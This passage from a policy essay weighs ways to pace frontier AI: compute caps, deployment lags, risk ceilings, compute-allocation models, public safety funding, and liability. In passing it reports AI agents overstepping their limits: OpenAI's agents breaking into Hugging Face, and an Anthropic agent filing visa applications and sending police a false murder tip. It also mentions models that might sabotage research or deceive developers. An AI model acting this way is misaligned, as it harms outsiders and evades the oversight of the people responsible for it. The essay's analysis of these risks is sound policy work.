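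Dean and Larsen admitted that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but thought extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. They worried most about misclassified work and computing done outside the company, partly because both can distort the totals without anyone lying. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule needs disclosures like these, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

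### Keeping new models out of AI research

A government could instead slow recursive self-improvement by keeping the newest models out of AI research. In an example from the AI Futures Project, only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist that research. The rule would slow progress a lot if new models are much better researchers than old ones, but only a little if they are slightly better, so people who doubt that self-improvement will greatly speed up progress have less reason to oppose it.

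The wait would also give people nine months to study a model before it could sabotage research or give its successor the wrong goals. Companies would probably sell a new model in the meantime, so the public would often see it before the company used it for research. Unlike Dwarkesh Patel's proposal, the nine-month rule would give companies no reason to release a risky model early.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. A company might describe a new model's work as testing, monitoring or safety research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt those activities, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to game. A company might also heavily retrain an old model and claim it was still the same model, so the law would need to specify which changes restart the nine months.

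Amodei (2026) adopted a milder form of this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He listed a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for legislation, but still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, for any model significantly more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

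Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Postponing the training run would gain only two or three days because other research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. These figures are medians from a forecasting model, and their ranges are very wide. If they are even roughly right, the voluntary measures are useful mainly as practice.

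elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged a cap on research compute to be as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and preferred a combination of the two. The cap slows progress immediately, while the waiting period matters more as AI does more of the research.

### A ceiling on risk

People want to slow AI because it is dangerous, so a government might prefer to limit the danger directly. Under AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal, several outside assessors would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, and a company whose average exceeded a set ceiling would have to reduce its risk. It could slow down, choose a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved.

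The group's example is a ceiling of about 1% a month for each of three companies. If they all used their full allowance and the risks were independent, the chance of a takeover within *n* months would be:

1 − 0.99^(3*n*)

The monthly ceiling would permit a total risk of about 40% over 17 months. The group thought the United States might achieve that level while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. But if the slower pace stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60%, so the total needs a limit as well.

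AI Futures Project called its figure of a 1% risk each month enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure in each hour of flight. But the group thought that keeping the risk down to even 1% a month might be extremely difficult during very rapid progress.

A company could game the risk ceiling by pressing the assessors to accept optimistic estimates. The group conceded that an institution that resists such pressure is hard to build, that competent assessors may not exist, and that a ceiling on near-term risk might not encourage long-term safety research. A hostile official could also use the ceiling to punish a particular company, because bias in a risk estimate is hard to prove. A limit on compute is less open to this abuse because it applies equally to everyone.

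In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a later post on the group's blog, Westover (2026) argued that nobody knows even in theory how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgments without a principled basis, and companies might continue dangerously with official approval. He also compared the method to braking only near the edge of a cliff without knowing how well the brakes work. As a stopgap, he preferred a limit on research compute, a six-month wait before companies could use new models for AI research, or both.

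Westover seems right about the current state of risk assessment. Anthropic's experts disagreed about how useful Mythos 5.1 was to a chemist, which is a much narrower question than whether a company's chance of causing an irreversible disaster next month is 1% or 3%.

### Who should give up the compute

If a law requires more safety research, the company must take the compute either from its customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare them. It describes one company from the time AI can do all its coding until AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At every moment the company divides its compute among three uses:

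*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Here *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety research, and *i* the share for customers. Without regulation, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The company then finishes in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that time.

For an AI of a given ability, research speed depends on the square root of the compute that the company puts into research:

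research speed ∝ √(*x* × total compute)

If the company halves *x*, research slows to about 71% of its former speed, not 50%. Because total compute doubles every six months in the model, the company makes up some of the lost time and finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. If it left only 5% for capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's example, it would finish after about 33 months, or about 28 months if the published safety work also advanced capability as much as another 5% of compute would.

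The square root also makes auditing errors somewhat less serious. A company that reported using 15% of its compute for capability research but really used 21% would do the research about 18% faster, although it used 40% more compute.

In Gan's model, each month that a powerful AI runs adds some danger, and so does each gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. Compute for more safety research can come from customers, which leaves the pace of capability gains unchanged, or from capability research, which slows it. The same amount of compute supports the same amount of safety research either way, but a slower pace gives the knowledge longer to build up before each advance. It also means that people spend more months exposed to each level of AI and customers wait longer for better models.

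Gan compares the two by how much danger each removes for a given loss to customers. The answer depends on how much of the research compute customers can use once the company has finished. If they can use all of it, they gain a lot from an early finish, so taking compute from them beforehand hurts them less than a delay would. If they can't use any of it, a delay hurts them less, and capability research should contribute compute too. The break-even point is when customers get 63.5% of all compute after the company finishes.

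In the baseline case, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. At a constant rate, this would be enough to raise the safety share from 5% to about 15%. Doing more safety research early is better, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger and customers lose less when models are weaker. With this timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Cutting capability research as well would lower the 51% by less than one percentage point.

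These inputs are judgments. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from AI Futures Project's example, and assumed that safety research was productive enough for a 12-month pause to cut the risk to 40%. Because Gan assumed that safety research works, the model is not evidence that it does. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumed, taking compute from capability research would reduce the danger less than taking it from customers. In the baseline, the danger also ends when the company finishes, and the model does not include rivals' reactions.

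The comparison is still useful because the answer depends partly on facts an auditor could check. Gan found that taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss in every case once research uses more than 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than paying customers. For a company like that, the compute should come from capability research even if customers could later use all of it.

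### A federal power to limit growth

No American law yet sets any of these limits. The draft SAFE AI Act would come closest, because it would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could then slow a developer whose models had each passed their tests but were improving faster than anyone could study them.

CAISI would need a way to measure growth. AI Futures Project suggested using a single index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeping some of the tests private so that companies couldn't train for them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which, like pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough.

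In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a perplexity limit would be good, but worse than other forms of pacing because a company could game it. They wrote that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look less advanced than it was. An index of many tests would be harder to game, though CAISI would have to keep replacing the tests as models mastered them.

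The timing may be a bigger problem. If the growth limit is among the measures with an 18-month delay and Congress passes the bill in January 2027, CAISI could not use the limit until July 2028. AI Futures Project wants strict pacing to begin when AI can automate all coding, and its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. The group recommended trying a safety share of 5% to 20% immediately, so that officials and companies could learn to run such a rule before they needed it.

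### Doubts about slowing down

The case for urgent limits depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which wants a larger budget for CAISI, regards the evidence for runaway progress as disputed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented internal data showing that AI was already speeding up the company's work, but acknowledged that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Research does not necessarily speed up as much, because experiments still take time and computing power. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that progress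 only looks exponential because investment has grown so much.

If that is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress a lot to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Given this uncertainty, a wait before using new models for research would be better, because it would slow progress much only if AI were greatly accelerating research. There is also a reason for pacing even without runaway progress. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without runaway progress, and a slower pace would give developers more time to prevent similar incidents with stronger models.

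Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. Judged by deaths alone, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Amodei and AI Futures Project expect a much larger reduction. Someone who thinks another year of research would teach people almost nothing about safety should oppose the delay.

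This calculation assumes that the delay ends. wolajacy feared that it might not, because AI development depends on enthusiastic investors, whom a pause would probably scare away for a long time. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk now. The danger seems real for a complete halt but is smaller for a rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers, since companies would still have growing revenue to show investors. Pacing also has a smaller downside if American developers are well ahead of their rivals, as Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, believes.

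A slowdown could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies kept buying chips and collecting data during a pause, they could use them all at once when it ended. AI Futures Project called such unused resources "dry tinder". Gan's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a company stops capability research for the first 12 months of the 18-month period, while its total compute keeps doubling every six months. When it resumes, it has four times as much compute and does research twice as fast. It finishes after about 23 months, so the year's pause delays the finish by only five months, and the dangerous period of rapid progress lasts about 11 months instead of 18.

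The pause could still be worthwhile if researchers learned enough during it. But a government that imposed one would have good reason to also limit the growth of computing power, or to lift the restriction gradually by raising the share of compute allowed for capability research. AI Futures Project thought the problem would be more serious under an international agreement, which might last for years or decades, than under a domestic slowdown of about a year. In its scenario for such an agreement, it even proposed that countries be able to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement collapsed.

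## Public money for safe-AI research

Instead of restricting developers, a government could pay for the research it wants. McGinnis argued in 2010 that this would work much better than regulation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can enforce rules on AGI research worldwide, so a country that restrains its own researchers gives an advantage to worse governments.
2. Researchers can find AI designs that do not endanger people.
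3. Public money would help them find those designs sooner.
4. Governments should therefore fund safe AI, and should not ban or heavily regulate AI research.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 was partly a reply to Bill Joy, who had suggested that scientists take an oath not to work on AI that might displace people. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, and governments to stop military researchers from keeping the oath. Even willing scientists would struggle to keep it, because nobody can easily predict which discoveries will lead to AGI. This is a good point, but it also counts against McGinnis's own plan, since a panel awarding grants for safe AI would have the same difficulty. The growth of huge data centers has also weakened the premise since 2010, at least within a country's own borders.

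To support premise 2, McGinnis assumed that programmers could make AI weigh human values. But he conceded that a drive for power might emerge if versions of an AI advanced by defeating one another, or even without anyone planning it. Modern training is uncomfortably close to the first case, since reinforcement learning also selects for success and no programmer writes the resulting goals. Safe designs may still exist, but finding them looks harder than McGinnis suggested.

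McGinnis favored distributing the money much as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists comparing proposals and choosing the best. He preferred this to detailed requirements because officials did not know what a friendly AI would look like. For the same reason, he doubted that a prize would work. The program would start small and grow if it got results.

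The argument also needs a premise that McGinnis did not list, that developers will use safe designs once someone finds them. If a safe design is slower or costs more to run, a careless developer can ignore it. McGinnis hoped that friendly AI would keep a head start and help people guard against other kinds. In 2010 a modest grant program might conceivably have produced the leading system, but today that would take many billions of dollars. A government that funds only research therefore has to hope that safe designs are cheap enough for companies to adopt by choice. If they aren't, the government will also need rules or liability, which premise 1 does not prevent it from applying at home.

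McGinnis's panels would choose projects that advanced AI and came with safeguards. Unlike most of today's safety funding, the money was partly meant to speed up AI progress, because McGinnis expected better AI to help governments foresee the dangers of other technologies, such as nanotechnology.

### Venture capital, open source and a Manhattan Project

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had proposed a different way to spend the money a year earlier. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the plan. A parent organization, "a kind of AGI VC company", would fund several promising teams and replace those that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. In the background, the organization would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team came close to AGI, it would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

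Legg's main reason was that nobody knew which approach would work, so relying on one provably correct design would almost certainly fail. That is sensible, but the plan rewards teams for progress toward AGI and leaves most of the safety work until late. The plan would work badly if the last stage were fast, or if making the winning design safe meant starting again. A government could use the same method but judge teams on safety, if it could measure safety well enough to know which teams to drop.

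In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard wanted developers to publish their designs. He argued that people who build superhuman AI are making decisions on behalf of all humanity and would be intensely tempted to serve themselves. Openness is the usual remedy for corruption, and it would also let many more people look for mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt similarly distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They pointed out that outsiders can take over a closed project by force and its own members can defect.

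Malicious people could use a published design. Hibbard expected well-meaning developers to stay ahead and use their AI to stop them. Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks, but admitted that nobody could say how far this would continue. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel still defends open and decentralized development as the best way to avoid catastrophe.

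The argument about finding mistakes was stronger when people expected AGI to be a program that others could read. A modern model consists mostly of weights, and nobody can find a dangerous goal by reading billions of numbers. Outsiders can learn a lot by experimenting on published weights, but the developer can never take them back. Hibbard also assumed that democratic governments would win the race to build superhuman AI because they controlled the most technology, but so far companies have led it.

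In *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (Brookings, 2015), Kaushal and Nolan argued for a much larger role for the state. They thought regulation would slow the teams that obeyed it and help those that didn't, which would be very harmful if the first superhuman AI came to dominate. They preferred that the state give money, staff and even formerly classified technology to projects that were both "beneficial" and "safe". Good teams would have to earn far more by joining than by staying out. If countries could not cooperate, the effort might grow into something like the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb.

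A funding agency could not reliably tell which projects qualified as "safe", because the control of superhuman AI is, as Kaushal and Nolan themselves said, arguably one of the field's biggest unsolved problems. If an agency could tell, a regulator could use the same criteria. Funding does have one advantage over regulation, since refusing a grant to a doubtful project does much less harm than banning it.

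In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China revived the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the commission as describing a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a very different aim from funding only safe work. The same paper gives a better reason for involving the state, citing a finding by the research organization RAND that, without official help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models. But a government could provide that help without running the research itself.

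### Which work to speed up

All of these plans try to change the order in which people develop technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this differential technological development, which he defined as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies." In biology, for example, a government would fund vaccines and try to delay biological weapons. Bostrom thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence when it arrived.

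Whether researchers learn to make AGI safe before developers build it can matter more than how quickly either happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety research needs five more years and that developers will build AGI in four. A discovery that saves the safety researchers eight months but also brings AGI forward by three would cut the gap from twelve months to seven. If it brought AGI forward by ten months instead, the gap would grow to fourteen, even though the discovery saved the safety researchers just as much time.

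The main difficulty is that nobody knows for certain which research to promote and which to delay. In 2002, for example, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnology was dangerous. By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, he was applying the same principle to AI and wanted researchers to work out how to control superintelligence before anyone built it.

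Sotala and Yampolskiy gave two more examples. Better communications networks might make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to break into, or they might be harder to attack. It may also be wise to delay AGI until people know which designs are safe, or to build it early, while computers are slow enough to keep progress gradual. Goertzel and Pitt favored building it early, and wanted AGI and theories of its ethics to develop together.

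The argument for building AGI early mostly fails now that hardware is no longer primitive. But for some kinds of work, the effect on safety is clear enough to guide funding. A tool that detects when a model is deceiving its developer seems much more useful for safety than for anything else, while a method that only trains larger models more cheaply does little for safety. A funder can choose projects that clearly help safety and accept that it will sometimes misjudge the rest.

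### How much money there is

Ten years ago, AI safety research had very little funding. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed two institutes with annual budgets of about $1 million each and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the first peer-reviewed grants in the field gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers.

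Britain now runs a larger program of the kind McGinnis had in mind. The AI Security Institute launched a fund of over £15 million in July 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*). By February 20, 2026, the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million), according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

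Only about one applicant in 13 got a grant, which suggests that a lack of good ideas was not the main constraint. The first round awarded over £27 million, according to the project's website, or roughly £450,000 per project (AI Security Institute grants can go up to £1 million). At that average, funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those proposals may have deserved rejection, but these figures are decent evidence for McGinnis's premise that money can bring research forward.

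ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, has backed the Safeguarded AI program with £59 million. The program aims to build AI tools that manage physical systems with quantitative guarantees about their behavior. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in late 2023 for research on safe learning systems, some of it from philanthropic sources. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. These figures cover different periods, so they don't add up to an annual total.

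Public funding for safe-AI research is tiny beside what companies spend on AI. The whole Alignment Project costs less than $40 million, while developers have announced several hundred billion dollars for data centers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because data centers mostly serve customers and companies also fund their own safety research. But the gap is so large that a fairer comparison probably wouldn't close it.

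In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on research, a third would be $3.3 billion, or about 90 times the Alignment Project's funding. Anthropic gave about 6% of its research compute to safety in one week of 2026, and would need to give more than five times that share to reach a third.

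A third is a rough judgment about priorities, and nobody has shown that it is the right amount. There may also be too few experienced safety researchers to spend that much well, at least at first. If a government raised its safety research budget a hundredfold next year, much of the money would probably go to higher salaries for people who already do this work. Steady growth over several years would give universities time to train more researchers.

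### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most ambitious company pledge, promising 20% of its compute over four years for aligning superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team meant to use it. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it close to 20%.

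The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total compute doubled every year, the pledged compute would be 1.25% of that total four years later. OpenAI published no schedule and appointed no auditor, so outsiders had to rely on former staff to learn what had happened.

OpenAI's later gift to the Alignment Project is much smaller but more dependable, because OpenAI has already handed over the money and can't take it back when a product team wants more chips. The gift is awkward because the institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models. The sum is probably too small to influence those tests, but a government that wanted much more money from AI companies would do better to collect it through a levy on every developer.

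### When safety research makes AI more capable

Capability spillover is progress in capability that results from work done for safety. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017, partly as a way to give AI goals that nobody could write down. Legg, Leike and Dario Amodei were among them. For a language model, it works like this:

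1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. People do this many thousands of times.
2. The developer trains a second model to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

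If the scores of answers A and B are *r*A and *r*B, the usual formula for the second step is:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Training with human feedback made language models more polite and less likely to produce abuse, but it also made them far more useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, whose success brought enormous investment into AI.

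So a technique from safety research probably helped start the present race. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, replied to this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that simpler methods would soon have made chatbots useful anyway, and that researchers needed practice with a basic technique before developing better ones. This seems right about the long run, but even a few months matter if safety research is behind.

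Spillover can also help safety techniques spread. Companies adopted the method quickly, without any law requiring it, because it improved their products. A safety technique with no commercial value would not speed up capability research, but companies might not use it. A funder that avoids all spillover may therefore pay for excellent research that companies don't use until a government requires them to.

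A related problem is how funders measure success. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models ordinary capability tests, combined each model's results into one score, and checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed those scores. Results on many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, followed the scores closely. Results on others did not, and more capable models did worse on a test that counts hazardous knowledge as unsafe.

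This shows that some "safety" scores rise whenever companies build better models, though it does not prove that safety research causes progress in capability. A government that paid for higher scores on such a test would be paying for something companies were going to produce anyway, and might mistake ordinary progress for progress in safety. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how closely a safety test tracks general capability, which takes little work. A grant panel could then reward improvements beyond what a model's general capability would predict.

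The debate over spillover, where safety research also advances capability, has since moved from benchmarks to compute. The AI Futures Project's plan to make companies publish their safety work and the later plan to count any job that improves capability as capability research both address this problem. Gan found that a government can set a company's safety share before knowing how productive safety research is and lose little, unless the safety work also advances capability. Public grants are easier to correct, because a panel that discovers a large spillover can decline to renew the grant.

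### Safer systems and greater risks

Even research without any spillover could backfire if it led developers to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose each release of a powerful model carries a 1% chance of disaster and new safeguards halve it. If a developer then releases twice as many models, the expected number of disasters stays the same, and if it releases three times as many, the public is worse off than without the safeguards.

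The classic evidence is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which argued that American safety standards had not reduced road deaths because protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. A later paper, Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than officials had claimed, and found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

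AI companies may compensate for safety measures by taking more risks, and may do so more than drivers do. A driver who takes a risk may die in the crash, while a developer bears only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe and gains a lot from releasing first. Human feedback is an example, since companies could hardly have sold chatbots to hundreds of millions of people if the chatbots had regularly insulted them. Human feedback made the chatbots acceptable, and their success then paid for much more powerful models.

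The danger is greatest when research makes a system look safer than it is. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, may reassure people even if a determined user can get around the refusals. Research on detecting hidden goals or defeating safeguards often shows that a system is less safe than its developer believed, so public funders can give it priority. But funders can't stop a company from using a real safety improvement to justify going faster. This is one reason to combine grants with limits on what companies may release.

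### Whether public money replaces private money

A company may spend less on safety research if it expects taxpayers to pay for it. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 35 years of studies on research in general, and about a third of them found that public money replaced private money. The NIH, which McGinnis uses as a model, has a better record. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by private companies.

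Drug companies respond this way partly because they can sell what they build on public research. An AI developer may be unable to sell a proof that some kind of design is dangerous, so the NIH result may not apply to safe-AI research. But if a developer was never going to pay for such a proof, government funding would not replace any of its spending.

The best reply is therefore to restrict grants to work that companies neglect. Some British grants already fund such work. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each for protecting systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from AI-related risks. No single developer has much reason to pay for that. Companies have far more reason to prevent embarrassing output from their own chatbots, so a grant panel should usually leave that work to them.

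The safety research that needs public money will change as companies change their priorities, so a panel could ask developers each year what safety work they already plan to do. A company might leave out a project in the hope that the public would pay for it. To discourage this, the government could require companies to match grants for research that mainly helps their own products, and pay the full cost only when the results would help everyone.

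## Liability, insurance, taxes and rewards

A government can change what developers lose from unsafe work or gain from safe work, then let them decide which safety research is worth paying for instead of leaving that to a grant panel. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent $50 million in expected harm to outsiders. A developer that pays nothing for the harm has little reason to buy the safeguard. It should buy it if the government makes it pay for the harm, taxes the risk by the same amount, or offers more than $20 million for using the safeguard.

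| Measure | When money changes hands | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | After the harm | A court judges who caused the harm and how large it was |
| Compulsory insurance | Before the harm, as premiums | An insurer judges the risk |
| Tax on risk | Before the harm | The government judges the risk |
| Tax on compute | When the developer buys or uses chips | The government measures the compute |
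| Prize | After somebody succeeds | Judges decide whether an entry meets the goal |
| Tax credit | After the developer spends money on safety | Tax officials decide which spending counts |
| Public purchasing | When the government buys a product | The buyer decides whether the seller meets its conditions |

### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue for harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution and

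*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss. A developer that left out the $20 million safeguard would be negligent, because the expected harm was $50 million.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay anyone the animal hurts, however carefully it was kept. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts to apply the rule for unusually dangerous activities to advanced AI, because no precaution removes all of its risk to digital infrastructure.

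Under strict liability, a jury does not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that even its makers do not fully understand. The developer also pays for harm that occurs despite every sensible precaution. Suppose a release would earn $20 million but cause $30 million in expected harm even with the best safeguards available. A careful developer would go ahead under a negligence rule, because it would owe nothing, but not under strict liability.

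Whether the public gains from cancelling that release depends on its other benefits. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says the strongest argument against strict liability is that it would inhibit innovation, but replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. However, developers don't collect all the benefits of their products. If users would have gained $100 million beyond what they paid, cancelling the release makes people worse off. This is a good reason to reward widely shared benefits separately, or to limit strict liability to the worst harms.

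A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes the narrower approach, applying strict liability only to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. They would have six years from discovering the injury to sue, and the developer could not shift its losses to someone else by contract, according to the institute's summary of the bill.

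### What liability needs in order to work

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. Weil was replying to three authors who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. The argument for relying on liability needs four premises:

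1. Victims can trace the harm to a developer.
2. Courts can put a price on it.
3. The developer can pay.
4. The developer expects to pay, and changes its behavior in time.

Premise 1 depends heavily on what developers record and disclose. Without a duty to disclose incidents, many victims would not know whom to sue. Porcaro recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had started filling in American visa applications and had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Kahn noted that this had happened months earlier and that the company had apparently found out only recently, from old logs. The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose such incidents immediately and help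 repair any damage.

Responsibility is also hard to trace when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product, since each can blame the others. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed this problem and the gap left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from December 9, 2026, cover software and do not require proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim under them, so a company hacked by an AI agent would need another legal basis. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would let courts hold several companies in the chain jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full damages from any one of them.

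Premise 2 is mostly sound for familiar harms. Courts regularly award damages for deaths, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, a million deaths would amount to more than $13 trillion. Courts would find it much harder to put a dollar value on a lasting loss of human control over AI, and no courts would exist to award damages after human extinction.

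Two problems weaken Premise 4. Lawsuits take years, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Ramakrishnan also warned that liability could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An internal report that describes a danger can help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan therefore considered liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse, and also wanted regulation that applies before any harm occurs. Strict liability reduces this problem because victims don't have to prove what the company knew, but a damaging report could still increase the punishment.

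Liability also doesn't cover harm that one developer causes by making another hurry. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that advances the frontier of AI, leading its rivals to take less care. If a rival then causes a disaster, no court could sensibly hold the first company liable.

Others would make someone besides the developer responsible. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* argues for separating users' liability from researchers' and for giving developers legal protection. The blog Hyperdimensional argues for contracts over lawsuits for most purposes, though it acknowledges that contracts do not deal with catastrophes. Neither approach handles rogue agents well. In the July break-ins, OpenAI was the user, and no contract with its customers would have protected the companies its agents attacked.

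### A company can lose only what it has

Premise 3 fails in exactly the cases that worry people most. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm:

- The expected harm is 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion.
- The developer's expected loss is 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has.

The developer therefore faces only 5% of the true cost. If a safeguard cost $10 billion and removed the whole risk, its benefit to the public would be ten times its cost, but the developer would lose money by buying it. Doubling the possible harm to $20 trillion would not change the developer's calculation. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a system that kills a million people. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets bigger.

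The problem is worse for smaller companies. A startup worth $5 billion that took the same risk would face 0.05% of the cost. Strict liability could even encourage a large company to move its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts made the parent company pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

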